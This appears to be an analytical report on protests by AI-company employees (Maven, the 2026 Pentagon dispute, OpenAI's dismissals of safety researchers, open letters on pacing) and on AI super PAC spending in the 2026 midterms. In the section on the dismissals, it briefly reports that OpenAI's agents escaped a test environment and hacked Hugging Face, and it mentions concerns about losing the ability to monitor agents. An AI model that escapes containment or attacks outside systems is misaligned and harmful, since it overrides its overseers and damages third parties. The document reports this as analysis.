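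He thought that universities' training of more specialists would weaken workers unless demand grew as fast. Estimates of the number of existing specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so it was hard to tell how scarce they were. He also wondered whether the community would stay united as it grew, since newcomers would not all have spent years at the same small conferences. Courses on AI ethics might offset this by making new graduates more willing to object.

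### Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the standard example of a successful protest. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to help analysts interpret images from its 1,100 drones and target strikes on the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September and tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018).

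Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. In April employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war". Belfield puts the number of signatories at 3,000, while *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts it at about 4,000. Nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. Executives played down the contract, saying it was worth only $9 million, but on 31 May The Intercept reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The next morning Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract.

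Unusually, there is evidence of a Google executive's reasons for not renewing the Maven contract. Three people told Gizmodo that Greene called the backlash terrible for the company and said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today (reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract*, 2018). *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) likewise reported that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. But Greene also told staff that the company had always described the contract as lasting 18 months, according to The Washington Times (2018), so Google could give in by letting it expire, without breaking an agreement.

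Google kept working on Maven until March 2019 and did not promise to refuse other military contracts. In June 2018 it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and in October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. Employees soon had to protest again, this time over Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote that it was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" to fight one project at a time.

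Belfield suggests seeing employees, managers and the government as three parties who each have a veto over military AI. The employees' veto worked at Google but did not stop Maven. Beatrice Nolan (2026) recalls in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone images. A government with several suppliers can get round a protest at any one of them.

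### The Pentagon dispute of 2026

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted its own Pentagon contract to rule out both uses, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use" and was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. The staff accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

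The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to chief scientist Jeff Dean asking for the same limits.

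The companies divided anyway. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the administration cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation previously used only for foreign companies. OpenAI signed its own deal within hours of the breakdown in talks. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. This fits Belfield's view that companies serving the public are vulnerable to bad publicity, though the boycott makes it hard to say how much employees influenced OpenAI's response.

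After Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting their competitor. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage the whole American AI industry.

Google also faced employee protest over military work that spring, but it did not back down. It agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military. Google's contract says its technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate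 human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a firmer guarantee about surveillance.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said layoffs had weakened employees since 2018, and that organising was harder because Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google had also dropped its public pledge on weapons in February 2025. A Google DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not even heard of the letter. About a quarter as many people signed as in 2018, although the company had roughly doubled in size. Belfield's doubt about cohesion seems justified in this case.

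Companies also had more to lose by refusing. In 2018 Google risked losing one programme and perhaps later contracts, but in 2026 it could see that the Pentagon had told every defence contractor to stop using Anthropic's products. Belfield's conditions describe the relationship between a company and its workers, and they take little account of a government that punishes a company for giving in to those workers. Even very scarce engineers may fail to persuade their employer if it fears the government more than losing them.

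### Brockman's second donation

OpenAI employees had more success over a political donation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation, and pledged another $25 million. At a meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to the group. An employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

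OpenAI responded on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. This pleased some staff, but Transformer found reasons to doubt that OpenAI was completely separate from the super PAC. Lehane had advised on setting it up, and the head of an affiliated non-profit had named OpenAI as one of his four funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had provided any money.

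In July, seven OpenAI employees were found to have given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he and his wife had no plans to give more to Leading the Future. He complained that the group had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*; Common Dreams, 2026, *'Stand With the People'*).

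For *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), Lovely obtained a set of internal messages from Slack, the company's chat system. According to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which summarises the messages in Arabic, employees warned that the donation was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Belfield's account would predict this threat, which was credible because a competitor with a stricter reputation was hiring.

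There are other explanations for Brockman's decision. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives' campaign to make the super PAC's money toxic. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) reports that Meta also took back $25 million of the $65 million it had committed to its own super PACs, mostly in July and August, and described the refunds only as "adjustments". Brockman and Meta may both have been reacting to public hostility towards AI money. But Brockman himself mentioned the effect on people at OpenAI, which is some evidence that employees influenced his decision.

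The seven employees' gifts totaled less than 1% of the $25 million that Brockman and his wife had already given. If staff complaints stopped the second payment, they had far more effect than the donations could. But stopping it was an easy concession, since it saved Brockman money and did not lose OpenAI any business. Leading the Future continued without the payment, and in October it was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

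### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the time of Brockman's reversal, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals became public in October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models' reasoning. Wang had publicly warned about the dangers of rushing to automate AI research.

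Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real cause was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next.

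OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as well as a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said they had championed the three researchers' voices. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints their full statement.

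Outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI has not described the additional breach. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented. Employees may have kept quiet out of fear, because they knew nothing about the investigation, or because they agreed with the company. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

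Rare skills did not protect three people from dismissal, whatever the reason. Employees' power depends on many of them acting together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. OpenAI could not have survived their departure, and the board reinstated Altman within days.

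### Whether AI weakens its makers' leverage

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which calls into question Belfield's assumption that they could not run with very few staff. Nobody has measured how this affects employee protest, so any claim about the effect is an inference.

If AI can do more of the routine work, a walkout by ordinary engineers will delay a company less. Laura Nolan said companies hope AI may even replace engineers, and the DeepMind researcher thought falling headcounts had already made resistance harder. But people still have to choose research directions, check the AI's work and decide whether a model is safe to release. Each of them now directs much more output, so losing one may hurt a company more. Leverage has probably shifted from ordinary engineers to this smaller group, and a petition with thousands of names may now worry a company less than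 the resignation of several leading scientists.

Automation cannot explain all of the decline. Reis (2025) had already observed in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened in recent years, and Google restricted internal discussion after Maven. If companies automate AI research itself, senior scientists could lose their leverage too, so those who want to use it have a reason to do so soon.

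### How open letters gather unlike signatories

An open letter lets people see how many others agree with them. Its organisers usually want many signatures from people with different views, so they keep the request short and leave out disputed questions. Four statements on the future of AI show how the request affects who will sign.

| Statement | What the signatories wanted | What they left open | Some of the signatories |
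|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Which risks matter most and what governments should do | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | How likely extinction is, how soon it could happen and which policies would help | Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
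| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | How to enforce the ban and who would judge when to lift it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | Whether and when anyone should use the tools | Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Shane Legg, John Schulman |

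More than 8,000 people eventually signed the 2015 letter, which came out of a conference in Puerto Rico. LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, could support it because it proposed only research, and the attached agenda covered jobs and law as well as the control of future systems. He later dismissed fears of extinction and did not sign the 2023 statement.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the extinction statement two months after declining to join the call for a six-month pause. The extinction statement was a single sentence that required nothing of their companies. None of the three signed the 2025 statement, which called for a ban that would have bound them. Its signatories included people from opposite ends of American politics, such as Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Rice, President Obama's former national security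 adviser.

Some action followed each statement, but other causes usually contributed. Days after the 2015 letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. He had attended the Puerto Rico conference, so the letter and the money probably came out of the same discussions. About a week after the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, but he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before the statement. Congress has not banned superintelligence since the 2025 statement, and President Trump's main action on AI in the following months was his order against state AI laws.

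### *Pacing the Frontier*

Unlike the other three statements, *Pacing the Frontier* was signed only by employees of AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026 and had 1,134 signatures late that evening, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Financial Express reported 1,293 before the end of the month. A figure in a later post by Wang implies 1,386.

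Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. An early count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduces, suggests a smaller share, about 4% across three companies. Trask counted 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's employees on LinkedIn. Half of these signatories worked for Anthropic, by far the smallest of the three. Senior staff signed at a higher rate, and Mowshowitz noticed that xAI employees were conspicuously missing.

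The statement's signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore ask only for help developing those tools, which a government could provide without delaying any model.

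Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, identifies three choices that widened its appeal. The organisers separated preparation from intervention, used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had used "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. As a result, people could sign for very different reasons. In the personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google compares AI to electricity and wants its introduction to serve the public interest. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote elsewhere that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the idea but warned that implementing it badly could make things worse.

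The statement is carefully worded, but both supporters and opponents can overstate what it asks for. Wang, who signed it, later described it as a petition asking the government "to pace AI development", which goes further than the text. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents ignored the distinction between developing the tools and using them.

Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so it was hardly a protest against management. Belfield's conditions for experts therefore fit it better than those for workers. The subject was prominent, the signatories had access to officials, and no law on pacing yet existed. They are weaker on credibility, since many would profit if rules held back their competitors, and on unity, since about 96% of the employees in Trask's count had not signed.

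That same week, President Trump said he was weighing "controls" on AI but did not want to "restrict" developers. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to prevent their tools from hacking other systems. That promise responds more directly to July's attack on Hugging Face than to the request for pacing tools. Several chief executives published proposals for pacing that autumn, but the attack may have prompted those as well.

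### The open-weight letter and the critics of both

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft and 24 other organisations published their letter against restrictions on open-weight models. They were responding to reports of a possible ban on Chinese models, but the letter does not mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out. It opposes only "premature" restrictions, so organisations that might accept some limits later could still sign. It also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but condemns unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. That condemnation may have reassured companies that sell closed models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

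OpenAI thus supported both letters within a week. The two requests are compatible as long as the best open models stay behind the frontier. Neither letter addresses what would happen if open models caught up. Pacing would then become much harder, because anyone could keep improving a published model and no government could recall it.

Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the letters would together produce a two-tier system. Open models would spread through the economy and public life, while a few companies that build the most advanced systems would help define the dangers and write the rules. The ethics network has long made similar complaints about corporate power.

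The criticism is more justified for *Pacing the Frontier*, which does not address who owns the technology or who would control the tools for slowing it. The open-weight letter warns against letting a few providers control advanced AI, and its signatories expect open models to increase competition among model developers and in chips, applications and services. But it proposes no direct limits on the largest companies, several of which signed it. Scott's objection does not show that either request is wrong. A government could develop pacing tools and permit open models while also using competition law against the largest companies, but neither group of signatories proposed that.

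## Election spending in the United States

Investors, executives and employees from the AI industry have also tried to influence policy by spending on elections. In the November 2026 midterms, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two rival groups of committees, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future shares the light-touch network's aims, above all federal preemption of state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, campaigns for the stronger safeguards that the safety network wants.

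### A method from the cryptocurrency industry

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and was openly modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors used in the 2024 elections. Dustin Duong of Americans for Financial Reform points out that Andreessen Horowitz and its executives gave heavily to both. The two groups also share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

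Fairshake's organisers raised a very large fund and made sure politicians knew about it. They spent heavily against one or two well-known opponents as a warning to others. They also supported likely winners in both parties, so they would have allies in Congress whichever party controlled it. Their advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency and focused instead on issues that might sway local voters.

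Fairshake spent about $10 million against its best-known target, Katie Porter, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry who lost the Senate primary in California. It spent similar sums to support two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won Senate seats in Michigan and Arizona (Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state*). It also helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, a sceptical Democratic senator from Ohio. newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*, a Greek version of a MarketWatch article, puts Fairshake's total spending at almost $200 million and credits it with helping to make Washington much friendlier to the industry. How much it helped is uncertain, because Brown was defending his seat in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11 points, and Trump had also promised to support cryptocurrency.

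Leading the Future copied the advertising as well as the fundraising. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for one that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he had "fought back against MAGA", and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also adjusted their treatment of Trump to suit the audience when they supported a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, in Texas. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), an advertisement for the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle praised her for standing up to drug companies and didn't mention AI either.

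Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject of AI, which voters in both parties distrust. Public First did not have that reason, because its demand for safeguards is popular. Its strategists probably thought other subjects would win more votes.

### How the money moves

Super PACs must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so for most of 2026 anyone could see who was paying for Leading the Future. By the end of March, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $25 million, and the Brockmans had given $25 million together (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*). The main committee passes most of its money to affiliates, which buy the advertisements. Koltai found that $20 million of the about $52 million it had paid out by the autumn went to Think Big, which works among Democrats, and another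 $20 million went to American Mission, which works among Republicans.

The affiliates' purchases are harder to trace. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that the affiliates had sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). By October, the amount sent through these companies had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The affiliates' reports name the companies but don't show which broadcasters, consultants or producers those companies then paid, which the Campaign Legal Center considers a breach of the disclosure rules.

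Public First's main body, Public First Action, is a "social welfare" non-profit, so US law does not require it to name its donors. Koltai found that it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, a super PAC for Republicans; and $1 million to a third that serves both parties. Each super PAC reports the non-profit as its donor, but the public record does not show who funded the non-profit. Jobs and Democracy received about three-quarters of its money from Public First Action (Transformer).

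Some of Public First's donors are known. Anthropic has given the non-profit $40 million. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the cross-party super PAC, and five other Anthropic employees together gave about $2.2 million (Transformer). Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This condition may change little, because the gift can pay for salaries and issue campaigns, freeing other donors' money for elections.

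Timing can also delay the disclosure of donors until after a vote. The Brennan Center, a research institute that studies election law, calls this a common way to get round the rules. Building the Future, a late addition to Leading the Future's committees, began advertising for candidates friendly to data centres in mid-October. It spent $2.5 million on one Senate race, and on 1 December Transformer still had no donors to list for it.

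These organisations announce larger sums than they report. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. In April 2026 it claimed a total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), but the main committee had then received only about $75 million, and it had received little more by October. The larger figures probably include money in bodies that do not report to the FEC and promised donations, such as a second $25 million from the Brockmans that never arrived. An inflated total can still help a group put pressure on legislators, because its threats depend on how much they think it can spend.

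### The smaller committees

Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Its supporters include union members and AI safety researchers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026), two groups that seldom share an organisation. It had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

Meta funds its own committees and concentrates on the states. One committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to counter state regulation of AI, as Gold (2025) explains in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Another is only for California. By late June, an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, had found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees.

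| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national framework in place of state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws kept | Strict safety rules and workers' rights | Fewer state rules on AI |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); its employees, over $3 million | Technology workers and union members | Meta, $65 million, of which it took back $25 million |
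| Structure | Main super PAC, an affiliate for each party, a non-profit | Main non-profit, a super PAC for each party and one for both | One super PAC | Several committees, mostly for state elections |
| Reported election spending | $37.3 million | About $26 million | Over $2 million | $1.9 million by June |

### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The law requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved much higher fines, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the law in December 2025.

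Bores was by then running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in effect decides the seat. Leading the Future made him its first major target. Its first ad against him, in December, was about AI. Later ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. Bores has said he left because of that work. This was an odd line of attack, since Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and its chief executive, Alex Karp, were among Leading the Future's backers, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. But hostility to ICE was likely to sway more Manhattan Democrats than an argument about state and federal powers.

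As of March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and Public First's side had spent $602,208 for him. A poll that Public First Action, which supported Bores, shared with Transformer showed a near tie, with Bores on 20% of the vote, Micah Lasher on 19%, Jack Schlossberg on 18% and George Conway on 13% (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Public First then greatly increased its spending. By the final count, Think Big had spent $8.16 million against Bores (Transformer's *Think Big*), and Jobs and Democracy had spent $15.03 million for him. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the race is slightly lower because it uses an earlier figure for Jobs and Democracy's spending.

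Lasher won on 23 June, and Bores came second. Leading the Future could tell other legislators that it had opposed the author of an AI law and he had lost. But Public First had spent $1.84 supporting Bores for every dollar spent against him, so the result is poor evidence that money decides such contests. Lasher also had other advantages, such as having once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. As Stan points out, Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future may have kept a specialist who had already passed an AI law out of Congress, but it did not get a sympathetic congressman in his place.

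Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*), but he also told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to the issue. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought Public First had failed too, telling Fortune (2026) that its backers had wanted to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. A week after the vote, Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favour AI regulation (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). This is the group's own explanation of its fundraising success, but it fits events at OpenAI, where Brockman dropped his second donation after employees complained. Ron Conway,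 Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### The November results

In a Bloomberg count republished by NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won, as did 10 of the 17 that Public First supported. Two of Leading the Future's 48 races were still undecided at the time, including that of Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi. If both candidates win, the group's total will rise to 43 and its win rate from 85% to 90%.

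| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners at first count | 41 | 10 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |
| Total spending, as Bloomberg gave it | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Average per candidate | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |
| Spending on candidates in federal filings | $37.3 million | About $26 million |
| Average in filings, without the Bores race | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |

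The two sets of totals differ because they count different things. Federal filings record independent expenditures, which is money spent urging people to vote for or against a particular candidate. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives $27.4 million for Leading the Future's spending in the primaries, and Stan gives about $10 million for the general election. Together, these figures come very close to the $37.3 million in the filings. Bloomberg's $54 million is much nearer to the main committee's total spending, which would include overheads and transfers. One transfer, $3 million to a state committee in Florida, does not appear in federal totals.

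Public First says it spent $63 million, a figure outsiders cannot check. Filings show $18.5 million from Jobs and Democracy and, up to 22 October, $7.4 million from Defending Our Values (Citation Needed's *Public First*). Some of the rest can be traced, including $3 million that Public First transferred to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53. Issue advertising by the non-profit may account for much of the remainder. By its own account, Public First outspent its rival, Leading the Future, but federal filings show that Leading the Future spent over 40% more.

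The averages depend just as much on what one counts. More than half of Public First's reported spending went on Bores. Without him, the filings show roughly $9.4 million for 12 candidates, or about $0.8 million each, compared with $0.6 million per candidate for Leading the Future. Public First appears to concentrate its money on fewer candidates than Leading the Future largely because of Bores's primary in Manhattan.

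Neither the win rates nor the averages measure influence, because Leading the Future mostly supported candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose that 40 of a group's 48 candidates each have a 97% chance of winning without help, and the other eight each have a 50% chance. The group should expect about 43 winners if it spends nothing. If it spends $50 million and 41 win, its win rate is 85%, but there is no evidence that its spending changed any result. A fair measure would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the group spent anything.

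Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Its largest general election commitment was to Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of the sum range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's later count of filings gives $5.2 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, lost after American Mission spent over $500,000 on each.

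Most of the Republicans Public First supported in close races also lost. Its winning candidates included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led work on Colorado's AI law. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, had narrowly won her primary in March with $1.6 million in support from Public First. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Flint and over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both lost (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). Two successes are too few to tell good judgment from luck, particularly as Flint was a Republican in a very bad year for his party.

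This spending was small compared with other technology money. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and Fairshake spent $166 million. Fairshake also had setbacks, including the Illinois Senate primary, where it spent more than $10 million opposing Juliana Stratton, who won (Fortune (2026)).

### Why the money stayed out of close races

According to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. The two main groups had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race. Some of the $5.2 million in late money for Graham came after the analysis, and her race became competitive only near the end. But even if all of that money were counted as spending on contested general elections, more than 85% of the spending would still have gone to primaries and safe seats.

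Critics of the industry think public hostility drove it out of view. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence, told MarketWatch that candidates no longer wanted Leading the Future's support. Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project said the method that worked for cryptocurrency did not suit AI, because most people rarely deal with cryptocurrency but encounter AI constantly and fear for their jobs and electricity bills. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so a lack of funds was not why it stayed out of close races.

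But Public First also retreated, even though hostility to AI should have helped its cause. It spent only about $1.1 million on general elections before the final week, partly because its super PACs had little cash left by the end of September. Both groups also had tactical reasons to prefer primaries. Few people vote in them, many candidates are unknown, and in a safe seat the primary settles who goes to Congress. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points to an opponent with the industry's support. A group that wants friends in both parties has another reason to avoid close general elections, because helping one party win control of the House will make enemies in the other.

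Public opinion had turned against the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. Exit polling also found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, but this result is less reliable. People readily agree that a subject matters when an interviewer names it, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that earlier polls had not placed AI high among the issues that decided votes. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Local votes are better evidence on data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

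It is much harder to say how many seats this hostility decided. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that successful Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania campaigned against data centres or technology companies. They included Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate two years after Fairshake helped remove him. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Republicans lost ground across the country. Graham might have lost even if the AI industry had given no help, or if her state had no data centres.

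### What donors may still have gained

Some of the spending may have been meant to frighten legislators whom Leading the Future never opposed. Sacha Haworth, also of the Tech Oversight Project, argued that the group set out to intimidate them into avoiding AI safety altogether. Such deterrence is hard to detect because it keeps bills from being introduced. The 2026 record makes the threat look weaker than Fairshake's. Leading the Future spent money against only one candidate, and that attack brought him $15 million from the other side. In 2024, no comparable committee defended cryptocurrency's critics. State legislators considering AI bills now have the examples of Bores, who lost, and of Wiener and Rutinel, who are going to Congress. If the spending still deters legislators, those facing difficult primaries can be expected to sponsor fewer AI bills in 2027 than similar legislators in safe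 seats.

Spending on safe candidates more plausibly gains donors access than changes who wins, since these candidates will be in office for at least two years and may take a donor's call. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center predicted that the spending would pay off once the new Congress meets. According to Bloomberg, a determined opponent needs much less support to stop or weaken a bill than its advocates need to pass it. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, similarly said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

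Leading the Future faces the same obstacle, because a preemption law would normally also need 60 votes in the Senate. If each side can only block the other in Congress, state laws stay in force, which suits Public First better.

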